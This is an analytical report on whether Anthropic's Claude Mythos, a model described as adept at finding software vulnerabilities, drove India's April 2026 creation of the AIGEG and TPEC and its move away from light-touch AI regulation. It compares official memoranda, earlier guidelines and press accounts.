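# Claude Mythos, risks to finance and energy, and India's AI governance push of April 2026

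## India's AI policy and Claude Mythos before the April reports

On 13 April 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up two bodies to steer the country's AI policy. The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) brings senior officials together under the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises it. Six days earlier the American company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Later in April the Indian newspaper Mint reported that officials saw a connection. Communications Today also ran the report, under the title *India weighs stricter regulatory framework for artificial intelligence*. In it, an unnamed official cited Mythos, the risk to sectors such as finance and energy, and explicit AI-generated content on the social media platform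 X as reasons for tighter oversight.

That account leaves open whether Mythos caused India's April push, sped it up, or gave the government a reason for something it had planned anyway. The question was still relevant in December 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), the ministry again cited new models that month, this time to explain why a policy paper was late.

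### Who makes AI policy, and what "light touch" meant

India has no single AI regulator. MeitY, the lead ministry, both promotes and regulates the technology. Regulators for individual industries also apply their own rules to AI. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) covers banks, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India covers the stock market. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the national agency for cybersecurity incidents in every sector.

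These institutions worked under what officials and lawyers call a light-touch approach, governing AI through existing laws, voluntary guidelines and sectoral regulators instead of a dedicated AI law. The fullest statement of this approach is MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), unveiled on 5 November 2025 according to the official Press Information Bureau release (2025), though Mint gave the date as 15 November. The drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It advised regulators to govern the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless these proved necessary.

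Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face action under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent is subject to the data protection act, and a bank that uses AI is accountable to the RBI. These rules all cover particular uses of AI by people or companies already subject to Indian law. They are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous because of what attackers could do with it. Attackers could use the model against a bank that has no dealings with its developer. The RBI can tell the bank to strengthen its defences, but it does not supervise the developer.

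India's light-touch approach still included binding rules. Amendments to its IT Rules came into force on 20 February 2026. Nadkarni writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that they required platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful "synthetically generated information", the legal term for content that a computer has made or altered. Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India* describes the system as layers of existing statutes, non-binding guidance, targeted amendments and sector rules.

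The approach was less settled than the label suggests. In March 2024, two years before Mythos, the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It withdrew the instruction after sharp criticism and issued a milder one (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The 2025 guidelines anticipated that some voluntary measures would become mandatory as the industry matured, and their long-term plan included new laws to deal with "emerging risks and capabilities". In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) said that the guidelines did not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems, although it called them principle-based and left enforcement to the sectoral regulators.

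Still, nothing in the months before April suggested that a general AI law was near. In January, Patel (2026) reported in *India bets big on existing laws to regulate AI* that India had rejected such a law in favour of a piecemeal approach. A stricter approach in April would therefore have been a change of direction, though the government had left itself room to make one.

### The two bodies and their ancestry

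The AIGEG is a ten-member group that coordinates AI policy across ministries, departments and regulators. It also studies emerging risks and legal gaps, and plans for AI's effects on jobs. The official statement, reported by the news agency PTI in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, calls it the apex body in India's AI governance framework.

The TPEC is a six-member standing panel of academics and industry representatives under S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant. It gives the AIGEG expert advice on technology, risk and regulation. The AIGEG sets the direction and the TPEC turns technical questions into something ministers can act on, according to the state broadcaster News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

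Both bodies grew out of proposals that predate Mythos. The November guidelines recommended creating an "AI Governance Group" and a "Technology & Policy Expert Committee" as short-term steps, and Law School Policy Review (2026) described the proposal on 16 January. The Economic Survey 2025-26, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, also appeared in January 2026 and referred to an AI Economic Council. In its *Global AI Brief* (2026), the law firm Khaitan & Co interprets the AIGEG as a merger of the proposed group and council, which would explain the word "Economic" in its name. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, also traces the AIGEG to the guidelines and the Survey, and does not mention Mythos.

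### What Claude Mythos is

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability. The software's maker normally fixes a vulnerability by distributing a patch, which users then have to install. A zero-day vulnerability is one the maker does not yet know about, so users have no patch to install if an attacker finds it first.

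Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), presented Claude Mythos Preview as a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, attributes this skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not to an effort to build a hacking tool. For a government, this is more worrying than a purpose-built tool, because any developer that makes its models better at programming may produce the same skill without trying to.

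Anthropic released the model only to eleven named partners, none of them Indian, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted defenders to repair important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. Carlini and colleagues noted that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched at the time of the announcement. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), from the same group, wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the components of an attack and then combine these into a complete one. In October 2026 Anthropic widened access by offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify under a verification programme.

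### The sequence of events

The dates below run from the guidelines to the 23 April meeting, the first at which Indian ministers discussed the new threat with banks. News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) refers only to "the latest AI Model", but Surabhi (2026), in *Mythos impact*, identifies the model that prompted the meeting as Mythos.

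| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | MeitY unveils the AI Governance Guidelines, which recommend an AI Governance Group and a TPEC |
| January 2026 | MeitY and X clash over sexually explicit images that users made with Grok, the platform's chatbot |
| January 2026 | The Economic Survey refers to an AI Economic Council |
| 20 February 2026 | Amended IT Rules on synthetically generated information come into force |
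| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| 13 April 2026 | MeitY issues the founding memoranda of the AIGEG and the TPEC |
| 16 April 2026 | The government announces the AIGEG in a press release |
| 18 April 2026 | MeitY announces the TPEC in a press release |
| April 2026, after the 13th | Mint reports that officials are considering a stricter approach and cites Mythos and Grok |
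| 23 April 2026 | The finance and IT ministers meet bank chiefs about the threat from new AI models |

### Cause, accelerant or justification

"India's April push" refers to both the founding of the AIGEG and the TPEC and the turn away from the light-touch approach that the officials described to Mint. Mythos could have strongly influenced what officials wanted from the committees even if it played no part in their founding.

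There are three possible readings of Mythos's role in either part. If it was a cause, the step would not have happened without it. If it was an accelerant, the step was already coming, but Mythos brought it forward or made it bolder. If it was a justification, the government would have done the same thing at about the same time, and Mythos gave officials a vivid way to explain it. The Mainstream's *India moves towards stronger AI regulations as risks across sectors grow*, a trade-press retelling of the Mint report, gives the second reading, saying that Grok and Mythos "accelerated the policy rethink". The word "accelerated" comes from the retelling. In Mint's version, the official spoke of a need for tighter oversight following recent developments, which is compatible with all three readings.

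Each reading leads one to expect different things in the record.

| Evidence | Cause | Accelerant | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans before 7 April | No serious plan for the step | A plan with no date, or a later one | A plan already on course for April |
| Founding documents | Tasks built around cyber risk from frontier models | Older tasks, perhaps with urgent additions | Older tasks and no trace of Mythos |
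| What officials knew by 13 April | Senior officials knew of the model and acted on it | They knew of it, and work then sped up | They need not have known; they cite it only afterwards |
| Finance and energy | New duties that answer the new threat | Regulators hurry work they had already begun | Meetings and warnings, with few new duties |
| Policy after April | Rules for powerful models themselves | Measures from the guidelines arrive early or in stricter form | Policy keeps to older concerns, such as deepfakes and jobs |

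Mythos cannot have inspired an expert committee that the ministry's drafters had named five months earlier, so the reading of Mythos as the cause does not explain why the two bodies exist. It could still explain why the memoranda are dated 13 April, though six days is a short time for drafting the terms of two bodies and choosing members from across the government. Most of this work was probably under way before Anthropic announced anything, which would fit either of the other readings.

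The officials' focus on finance and energy could have come from either Anthropic's Mythos announcement or the November guidelines. The announcement mentioned banking systems and power grids. The guidelines had already listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a national security risk, singled out energy grids for protection, and called finance a priority sector.

Grok also makes it harder to judge Mythos's influence, because the official gave Mint both as reasons and they point to different policies. A government reacting to explicit images would probably tighten the rules for platforms, as India had begun doing in February. Rules on testing or access for frontier models would be much harder to trace to Grok. If the policy that followed April consists mostly of labelling requirements, then Mythos had little influence on it, whatever officials said.

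The bank meeting is the strongest evidence from this period that the model influenced anyone in government. Two cabinet ministers discussed the danger with bank chiefs sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. But the meeting came ten days after the founding of the AIGEG and the TPEC, so it cannot show what MeitY had in mind on the 13th. If the founding papers did not mention the model, that would not rule out its influence, because officials can speed up a plan by signing an existing draft sooner without changing it. Determining whether the model sped up the plan or was used to justify it requires evidence about timing, such as a changed timetable or a briefing that came before a decision.

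## What unnamed officials told reporters

The claim that Mythos pushed India towards tighter AI rules rests largely on one person's account in a single newspaper report, published by Mint in April 2026. Communications Today reprinted the report with a credit to Mint's website but no date.

The Mint article most likely appeared between 13 and 23 April. Mint had seen copies of the 13 April notifications that founded the AIGEG and the TPEC, and it placed the launch of Mythos "earlier this month". Retellings were online by 23 April. The article does not mention that day's meeting between ministers and bank chiefs, which a reporter writing about Mythos and finance is unlikely to have left out. If it did appear in that period, the official who told Mint that financial services were at risk was not repeating publicity from the bank meeting.

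### Two officials, three claims

Mint attributed its account of the government's thinking to two senior officials "familiar with the matter". It did not identify their ministry or explain their connection to the committees. Between them, the officials said that the TPEC's advice might depart from the light-touch guidelines, that recent events had created a need for tighter oversight, and that India might one day pass an AI law covering every sector. Later coverage often merged these three claims.

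One official said the approach the TPEC was considering for various sectors "could be different from the light-touch governance guideline" of November 2025 because AI was changing fast. The official added that "the government never said that its stance on AI regulation will never change". None of this official's quoted remarks mentions Mythos. They are also milder than Mint's paraphrase of both officials, in which the TPEC's recommendations were "likely to significantly differ" from the guidelines. Advice that "could be different" might even fit within the guidelines, under which some voluntary measures were expected to become mandatory in time.

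The TPEC was at most ten days old, so it was early to forecast its advice. Both officials told Mint that neither body had a date for its first report or a set list of issues to work on. MeitY's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes the committee as a standing advisory body, which fits with the lack of a deadline. An official who could already describe the direction of its recommendations was probably reporting what the government wanted, since the committee had hardly had time to reach its own conclusions. The IT ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, chairs the committee, so the ministry's wishes would carry weight.

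The TPEC's membership gives some reason to doubt the officials' forecast that it would move away from the November guidelines. According to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), Balaraman Ravindran headed the committee that drafted those guidelines. He is also one of the TPEC's six members. A shift was still possible, as the policy had changed before. The November text was a heavily revised version of a framework that the government had put out for consultation in January 2025, long before Mythos.

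The other official made the remaining two claims, and was the only one to mention Grok, Mythos, finance or energy. Mint paraphrases this official as saying that recent developments, including two controversies over explicit content from Grok, the chatbot on X, had created the need for tighter oversight. Mint then calls the launch of Mythos "also a cause of alarm" without attribution, though this is presumably the same official's view. It next quotes the official directly as saying that the capabilities of a model like Mythos "can put various critical sectors at risk, such as financial services or energy".

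The official's quoted words describe a danger. Mint's paraphrase links that danger to the need for new oversight, but doesn't make clear whether this official alone, the IT ministry or the cabinet was alarmed. The official cited no incident at an Indian bank or power company and did not explain how an attack might unfold. Finance and energy were examples ("such as"), and energy appears nowhere else in the article, so that one word in the quotation is the only evidence so far that Indian officials were worried about Mythos and the energy sector in particular.

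In the same quotation, the official said the government would keep all options open, including "the eventual possibility of an AI law across sectors". This was the closest either official came to connecting Mythos with a particular policy, and the connection is loose. The official mentioned the law only as a possibility, and did not say what it would contain or how it would reduce the risk to a bank.

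Neither official said that Mythos had led the government to found the two bodies, and a Press Information Bureau paper from February confirms that the plans for both were older than the model. The Mint article could easily give readers the impression that Mythos was the cause, because it opens with the new committees and then turns to Mythos as a reason for alarm. The IT ministry did not answer Mint's questions before publication, so Mint had no official confirmation of any of the three claims.

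### The industry voices

Two people in the article spoke under their own names. Ashish Aggarwal is vice-president of public policy at Nasscom, the trade association of India's software and IT services companies. Vinayak Godse is chief executive of the Data Security Council of India, another industry body. Both organisations have members on the TPEC, so the two men had some knowledge of the government's plans but also a stake in them.

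Aggarwal said there was now broad agreement that AI "cannot be approached only through a sectoral lens". He called it a horizontal technology, one that every industry uses. He said rules for particular sectors would continue to apply, but the government also needed a coherent approach to AI as a whole. This argument for general AI rules does not depend on Mythos. For example, if a bank and a hospital use the same language model, regulators working separately may treat the same fault in it differently. Aggarwal wanted policy to be "enabling and practical for India's AI growth" rather than strict.

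Nadkarni notes that the new structure left out sectoral regulators, including the RBI and the Securities and Exchange Board of India, and that this raised questions about how comprehensive it was. The omission also casts some doubt on the idea that Mythos shaped the two bodies, because a government that designed them around a threat to banks would have had good reason to include the banking regulator.

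Godse came closer than either official to explaining how a model could endanger whole sectors. He told Mint that many of India's digital systems run on infrastructure that could be vulnerable to the "unprecedented cyber attack capabilities" that AI models had shown. If many services share infrastructure, a flaw in it exposes all of them, and an attack on one may spread to others. Godse spoke of "catastrophic and cascading impact" on critical sectors.

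He also said that several other models could do similar damage, including open-source ones with workflows built for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If he was right, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos protected India only in part, and an agreement with the company would not solve the problem either, because anyone can download the open-source models. His claim also makes it less likely that Mythos alone caused a change in policy. Someone who thought several models posed this danger had reason to want action even before Anthropic announced Mythos, though the announcement may have made it easier to persuade others.

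Godse wanted the government to understand the risks of the technology "at foundational and deeper levels", and to plan for the present, the next 12 months and the next two to three years. This departs further from the light-touch approach than anything Aggarwal proposed, because the November guidelines had focused on applications of AI. As the head of a data security organisation, Godse could be expected to put cyberattacks first.

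### Other officials, other reasons

Officials spoke to Business Standard as well as Mint that month. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that the AIGEG was expected to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of language models and chatbots. Rediff reprinted the article on 29 April, but the original was about a week older, because Vision IAS's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* (2026) and Angel One's *India Plans Legal Framework for AI Companies and Tech Oversight* (2026) both summarised it on 21 April. Mint and Business Standard therefore probably interviewed officials about the same two committees within days of each other.

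Business Standard's sources gave a different reason for new rules. One official told Aryan that India had rules for internet companies but that AI presented different challenges, and that companies that develop and offer AI tools "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws". The framework would apply to every company that operates or offers AI tools in India. It would include regulatory sandboxes, which Aryan oddly describes as limits that AI products "must not overstep". A sandbox is normally a supervised setting in which a company can test a product before releasing it widely, and EnterpriseAM's *India draws up a unified AI regulatory framework* explains the term that way.

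The officials also expected the AIGEG to direct most funding to a few uses of AI that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months, probably in healthcare, agriculture and education. They expected it to consult companies about which jobs AI would affect and to make retraining a priority.

Aryan's article does not mention Mythos in its opening summary of key points or in its account of the proposed framework. Vision IAS, EnterpriseAM and Angel One do not mention it either, and none of them lists finance or energy as a sector at risk. The closest reference is in The Mainstream's *Govt moves toward legal framework for regulating AI companies and tech oversight*, another retelling, in which officials said that concern about emerging AI capabilities had made coordinated governance more urgent. It specifies the capabilities of large language models and "advanced automation tools", so the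 concern could be about Mythos, but it could also be about chatbots and unemployment.

A third account was more cautious about legislation than either newspaper's. In Infinity Compliance's *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*, a reposted newspaper report from after 18 April, an unnamed MeitY official said that India did not need a dedicated AI law for now because AI there was still in an early, innovation-driven phase. The government had not ruled out a later law. The official also played down the power of the AIGEG and the TPEC, saying their role was "only to advise the government" and their recommendations would not be binding. The report traces both bodies to the November guidelines and the Economic Survey.

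| | Mint | Business Standard | Infinity Compliance's repost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Two senior officials, ministry not given | Senior officials, ministry not given | One MeitY official |
| Prospect of an AI law | An eventual possibility | The AIGEG expected to push for a legal framework | Unnecessary for now, but not ruled out |
| Reason for acting | Rapid change in AI, Grok, Mythos | Internet rules do not meet the challenges of AI | Earlier recommendations to set up the bodies |
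| Sectors mentioned | Finance and energy, as sectors at risk | Healthcare, agriculture and education, as priorities for funding | None |

Only one of these three accounts mentions alarm about Mythos, which is modest evidence that it was not the main reason for the turn away from the light-touch approach. The evidence is only modest because reporters choose which questions to ask and which answers to print, and an official asked about company accountability may have no reason to bring up hacking.

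The framework in Aryan's report would also be poorly suited to the danger that Mint's source described. Mythos was not on general release anywhere in April, and a rule about products on the Indian market would do little to stop an attacker abroad from using such a model against an Indian bank. Officials thinking mainly of Mythos would probably have talked about defending the bank or getting Indian organisations access to the model.

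### How far the testimony can be trusted

The Mint quotation is good evidence that by late April at least one senior official knew of Mythos, regarded it as a danger to important sectors, and thought it worth citing to a newspaper to explain AI policy. This is notable because Anthropic had announced the model no more than a few weeks earlier. But the official spoke after the founding of the AIGEG and the TPEC, and did not say when anyone in the ministry had first heard of the model. Neither official said that the government had brought a decision forward or changed a draft because of it.

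Because the officials are unnamed, readers cannot tell whether Mint's official worked on the committees, had merely heard about them, or also spoke to Business Standard. A count of the unnamed officials in the three accounts therefore cannot show that only one in four or five cared about Mythos.

It is also hard to know whose view an unnamed official represents, because the Indian government has been divided over AI regulation. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2024 that MeitY favoured a light touch while other parts of the government wanted more regulation. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention". One official suggested to Carnegie's researchers that the unpopular advisory of March 2024 resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea.

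The episode is a reason for caution about the April reports. An unnamed official explained a government decision in a way that shifted blame away from the ministry. The explanation may have been true, but nobody outside the government could check it. An official who already wanted stricter AI rules in April 2026 would have found Mythos a convenient argument, and one who wanted to protect the light-touch approach had reason to call a law unnecessary. The difference between Mint's official and the MeitY official in Infinity Compliance's repost may reflect such a disagreement, or it may be only a difference of emphasis, since neither ruled out a law.

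In July Krishnan said on the record that the time had probably come to consider separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Mint's source had already talked up that possibility, and so was evidently well informed, or lucky, about where policy was going. This makes the rest of the testimony somewhat more credible, but the official could still have given only the most presentable of several reasons for the policy.

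MeitY explained in December why its consultation paper was late, Hindustan Times reported. That explanation was more specific than anything in the Mint article, and outsiders can compare it with the paper's original timetable. Neither official told Mint in April about a decision that anyone could check in this way.

### How the claim grew in retelling

Other outlets repeated the Mint report within days, and some made its claims stronger. The clearest example is StartupTalky's *India Govt Considers Stricter AI Governance Framework as Risks Grow*, which said that both Mythos and the Grok controversy had increased worries about banking, electricity and digital infrastructure. In Mint's report, the official connected only Mythos with finance and energy, and mentioned Grok separately because of its explicit images on X. The official did not list "digital infrastructure", which may echo Godse's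 remarks.

StartupTalky also removed some of the hedging. Mint had written that the TPEC was preparing guidelines which, in the opinion of experts, "could" see India give up its light-touch approach. StartupTalky wrote that the committee was working on "new rules" that "would" lead India to abandon it. Since rules are usually binding and guidelines may be voluntary, its readers would expect something both more certain and more binding. Mint had also said the recommendations were likely to differ "significantly" from the earlier guidelines, while StartupTalky called them "drastically different".

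The Mainstream kept the officials' quotations almost intact but added the claim that Grok and Mythos had "accelerated" the rethink. The addition is easy to miss because a real quotation about Mythos follows it and appears to support it.

A different explanation for the claim had also appeared by the middle of the year. In a discussion published by JGU, an Indian university, a law professor said that the Mythos saga had "possibly" made India realise that "it is not at the regulatory table", and that this had prompted a shift in policy. The professor was referring to later public remarks by Vaishnaw and Krishnan about a new law. On this account, India was concerned about its lack of influence over how others develop and control powerful models, whereas the official in April had talked about the danger to banks and energy companies. India could well have had both concerns, but neither of the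 officials who spoke to Mint mentioned influence.

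## What the founding documents say

MeitY set up the AIGEG and the TPEC with two office memoranda, the short written orders that Indian ministries use for internal business. Both are dated 13 April 2026 and carry the same file number and the name of a deputy secretary, Ashma Gandhi. The only authority they cite is the approval of the IT minister, Vaishnaw, with no mention of a cabinet decision or a statute. He could therefore decide when to issue them, and could have brought the founding forward because of Mythos.

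The file is probably much older than the model. Its number includes "2023", and Indian ministries usually number a file by the year they open it. According to MeitY's history of the November guidelines, the government set up an advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser in 2023. A subcommittee of that group wrote the first draft of the guidelines.

### The AIGEG's members and tasks

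MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) fills the ten seats by office and names no individuals. The IT minister is the chair and the ministry's minister of state, a junior minister, is vice-chair. The other members are:

- the Principal Scientific Adviser and the Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the secretaries of the departments of telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology
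- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat
- the IT ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, who convenes the group

The memorandum gives the AIGEG nine tasks, five of them general. The group is to coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators, issue guidelines so that firms comply with local laws, oversee national initiatives on AI governance, promote responsible innovation, and develop India's position and strategy.

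Three more concern jobs and deployment. The group must work with industry to draw up a ten-year roadmap that estimates which jobs AI will affect, where, and how far it will automate them. It must sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills, laws and workforce are ready. It must also assess AI's effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them, taking into account India's many informal workers.

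Only one of the tasks, to study "the emerging risks of AI, regulatory gaps, and need for legal amendments", clearly covers a model like Mythos. The wording is broad enough to include a biased hiring tool as well as a model that finds zero-days. It also refers to amending existing statutes, not to a new AI law.

Neither this memorandum nor the TPEC's mentions a model, an AI company or a cyberattack, and neither names finance or energy as a sector. The seat closest to finance belongs to the secretary of economic affairs, who comes from the finance ministry. But banks fall under that ministry's Department of Financial Services, which has no seat. The power ministry has no seat either.

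The officials who spoke to Business Standard that month may have been describing the memorandum. Their call to hold AI companies accountable under domestic laws is close to the AIGEG's second task, and their remarks about jobs and retraining match the tasks on labour. But Mint's official raised two subjects that the memorandum does not mention, Mythos and Grok.

### The TPEC's members and tasks

Krishnan chairs the expert committee. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) names two academics as members, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other members represent the industry bodies Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India, and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology.

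The committee has six tasks. It gives the governance group expertise, briefs it on matters of national importance, identifies risks and regulatory gaps, follows AI policy abroad, and advises on diplomacy. It must also "provide inputs on new and emerging capabilities of AI".

This last task, keeping the government informed about new AI capabilities, fits Mythos better than anything else in the two documents, but its wording predates the model's announcement. The ministry had used the same phrase, "new and emerging capabilities of AI", five months before the memorandum, in the guidelines' list of subjects for the committee's briefings. Someone who read only the memorandum could reasonably take the clause for a response to Mythos, because the memorandum came six days after Anthropic announced the model and its startling new capability.

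### Where the wording came from

Mint dates the guidelines to 15 November 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), the official release of a statement to Parliament, gives 5 November. The guidelines' file name on the government's website contains "2025115", presumably for the same day.

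Nadkarni gives a third date, placing the release at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. The confusion may come from a government background paper of 15 February, which lists MeitY's guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", although they had been public for three months. All three dates fall before 7 April, so the comparison with the memoranda holds whichever date is right.

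The other source is the Economic Survey, which the finance minister tabled in Parliament on 29 January 2026 (Bhanote, 2026, *Economic Survey 2025-26*). Its chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, proposed an AI Economic Council to control the pace at which India adopts AI. The chapter argued that because India has abundant labour, companies that replace workers too quickly could destabilise the country.

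The table shows whether the government had recommended each feature of the two bodies before Anthropic announced Mythos. "Survey" means the Economic Survey.

| Body | Feature in the April memoranda | Recommended before 7 April 2026? | Earlier source, or what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGEG | Existence | Yes | Guidelines, as a short-term step |
| AIGEG | Name | In part | Guidelines had "AI Governance Group"; Survey had "AI Economic Council" |
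| AIGEG | One body for governance and economic effects | No | Survey proposed a separate council |
| AIGEG | IT minister as chair | No | Guidelines suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser |
| AIGEG | Seats for MeitY, telecommunications, science, NITI Aayog and the Principal Scientific Adviser | Yes | Guidelines |
| AIGEG | Seats for the minister of state, the Chief Economic Adviser, economic affairs and the National Security Council Secretariat | No | Not in the guidelines' suggested list |
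| AIGEG | Coordinate policy across government and regulators | Yes | Guidelines |
| AIGEG | Hold firms accountable under local laws | Yes | Guidelines |
| AIGEG | Oversee national initiatives | Yes | Guidelines |
| AIGEG | Promote responsible innovation | Yes | Guidelines |
| AIGEG | Study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and legal amendments | Yes | Guidelines |
| AIGEG | Develop India's position and strategy | Yes | Guidelines |
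| AIGEG | Ten-year roadmap, including effects on jobs | Yes | Survey |
| AIGEG | Sort uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" | Yes | Survey |
| AIGEG | Assess labour-market effects in advance | Yes | Survey |
| TPEC | Existence and name | Yes | Guidelines |
| TPEC | MeitY's secretary as chair | No | Guidelines did not suggest a chair |
| TPEC | Seats for academics | Yes | Guidelines, by field of expertise |
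| TPEC | Seats for three industry bodies | No | Guidelines listed fields of expertise, not organisations |
| TPEC | Give the group expertise | Yes | Guidelines |
| TPEC | Brief it on matters of national importance | Yes | Guidelines |
| TPEC | Provide inputs on new AI capabilities | Yes | Guidelines |
| TPEC | Identify risks and regulatory gaps | Yes | Guidelines |
| TPEC | Track AI policy abroad | Yes | Guidelines |
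| TPEC | Advise on diplomacy | Yes | Guidelines |

The ministry copied twelve of the fifteen tasks almost word for word from the guidelines, including the one on emerging risks. It took the other three from the Survey and reworked them a little more. For example, it changed the Survey's category "deploy now" to "deploy".

The ministry gave the same account of the bodies' origins in public. Its press release of 16 April, which The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* reproduces, presents the AIGEG as giving "formal effect" to recommendations in the guidelines and the Survey. Its statement on the TPEC two days later, as News On AIR reported it, promised a "future-forward approach". Neither statement mentioned Mythos, which had been public for nine days when the press release came out. Officials may already have been using the model to justify the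 new bodies that week, but not in official statements.

### Could the ministry have done it in six days?

The memoranda make it more plausible that a ministry in a hurry could have done the paperwork in the six days after 7 April. An official could copy fifteen tasks from published documents in an afternoon. Choosing members was also relatively easy, because nearly all the AIGEG's seats go automatically to whoever holds a particular post, and four of the sixteen seats on the two bodies go to organisations that pick their own representatives.

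The TPEC memorandum says that the committee will support the "AI Governance Group", the name used in the November guidelines, even though the ministry founded that group as the AIGEG on the same day. Someone probably drafted at least part of the memorandum before the name changed, and nobody updated it. This is equally consistent with officials working at a normal pace from an outdated draft and with officials quickly issuing a draft they already had.

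The decision to merge the governance group with the economic council most likely came in the 57 days between mid-February and 13 April, only the last six of which followed Anthropic's announcement. The Survey still treated them as separate bodies on 29 January. The background paper of 15 February also listed only the AI Governance Group, although it was summarising the guidelines and might not have reflected later plans. The merger also added three tasks about jobs and deployment, which makes it an unlikely response to a hacking threat.

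Neither the guidelines nor the Survey set a date for the new bodies. The guidelines listed them among the short-term steps without defining "short-term", and the Survey recommended that the first phase of AI policy focus on "operationalising already announced institutions". This is what one would expect if Mythos sped up the government's plans, since a plan with no date is easy to bring forward. But the government had other reasons to act in the spring. The AI summit was over, the Survey had just repeated the call for new institutions, and on 30 March the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology had presented its own report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

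### The membership is where Mythos could have mattered

The tasks predated Mythos, so any influence it had on the content of the memoranda must have been on the membership, where the ministry departed from the guidelines several times.

The new seat for the National Security Council Secretariat is the best candidate. The secretariat advises on threats to the country, and a model that can break into critical software is such a threat. The guidelines had not suggested the secretariat for the governance group, but they had recommended experts in national security and law enforcement for the TPEC. The ministry set up the TPEC without any, so it may simply have moved the security expertise to the governance group. It also had an older reason to want that expertise, because the guidelines listed threats to national security among six main categories of AI risk.

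Making a cabinet minister chair instead of the Principal Scientific Adviser gave the group more political weight. A government worried by Mythos might have wanted that, but the merger explains the change about as well, because a body that has to reconcile technology policy with employment across several ministries needs a chair the other ministries will listen to.

The two economic officials almost certainly owe their seats to the Survey. The Chief Economic Adviser's team in the Department of Economic Affairs writes the Survey, so the people who proposed the economic council gained a place on the body that absorbed it. The Data Security Council of India brings knowledge of cyberattacks to the TPEC, but two other industry bodies also got seats, which suggests that the ministry wanted general industry representation.

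The guidelines had suggested seats for the home and foreign ministries, but neither has one. These omissions suggest that the body was not set up in response to Mythos, since the home ministry deals with cybercrime and the foreign ministry would be useful in negotiations over a model that an American company controls.

The memoranda also omit the AI Safety Institute, although the guidelines recommended that it test AI systems and give both bodies risk assessments. The institute can still advise them, but officials who had just learned of a dangerous new model would have had an obvious reason to include it.

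The April text is less specific about energy than the November one. MeitY's November guidelines proposed that law enforcement agencies work with the AI Safety Institute and the TPEC on using reports of AI incidents to protect critical infrastructure, "such as telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants". The TPEC's tasks in the April text include nothing similar. If Mythos had made the ministry more worried about power grids by 13 April, it would probably have kept or strengthened that proposal.

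### The missing regulators

The RBI, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the telecoms and competition regulators, and the Data Protection Board all lack seats on the AIGEG, according to Nadkarni. The ministry chose not to follow the guidelines, which had suggested seats for all five and for the bodies that oversee medical research and universities.

An opinion piece in ThePrint also objected to the defence ministry's absence, and argued that "coordination is not the same as command". The second point is more serious because adding members to the AIGEG would not fix it. The memorandum lets the AIGEG issue guidelines but not direct regulators, and an office memorandum could not override the laws under which the RBI and the other regulators operate.

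The government can reasonably reply that the AIGEG's first task is to coordinate policy with sectoral regulators, and that the secretary of economic affairs can speak for the finance ministry. The new structure lets regulators "retain their domain-specific roles", according to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*. The guidelines' call for a "small" group was also hard to reconcile with their membership list of at least fourteen institutions. There is a case, too, for keeping independent regulators off a committee that a minister chairs.

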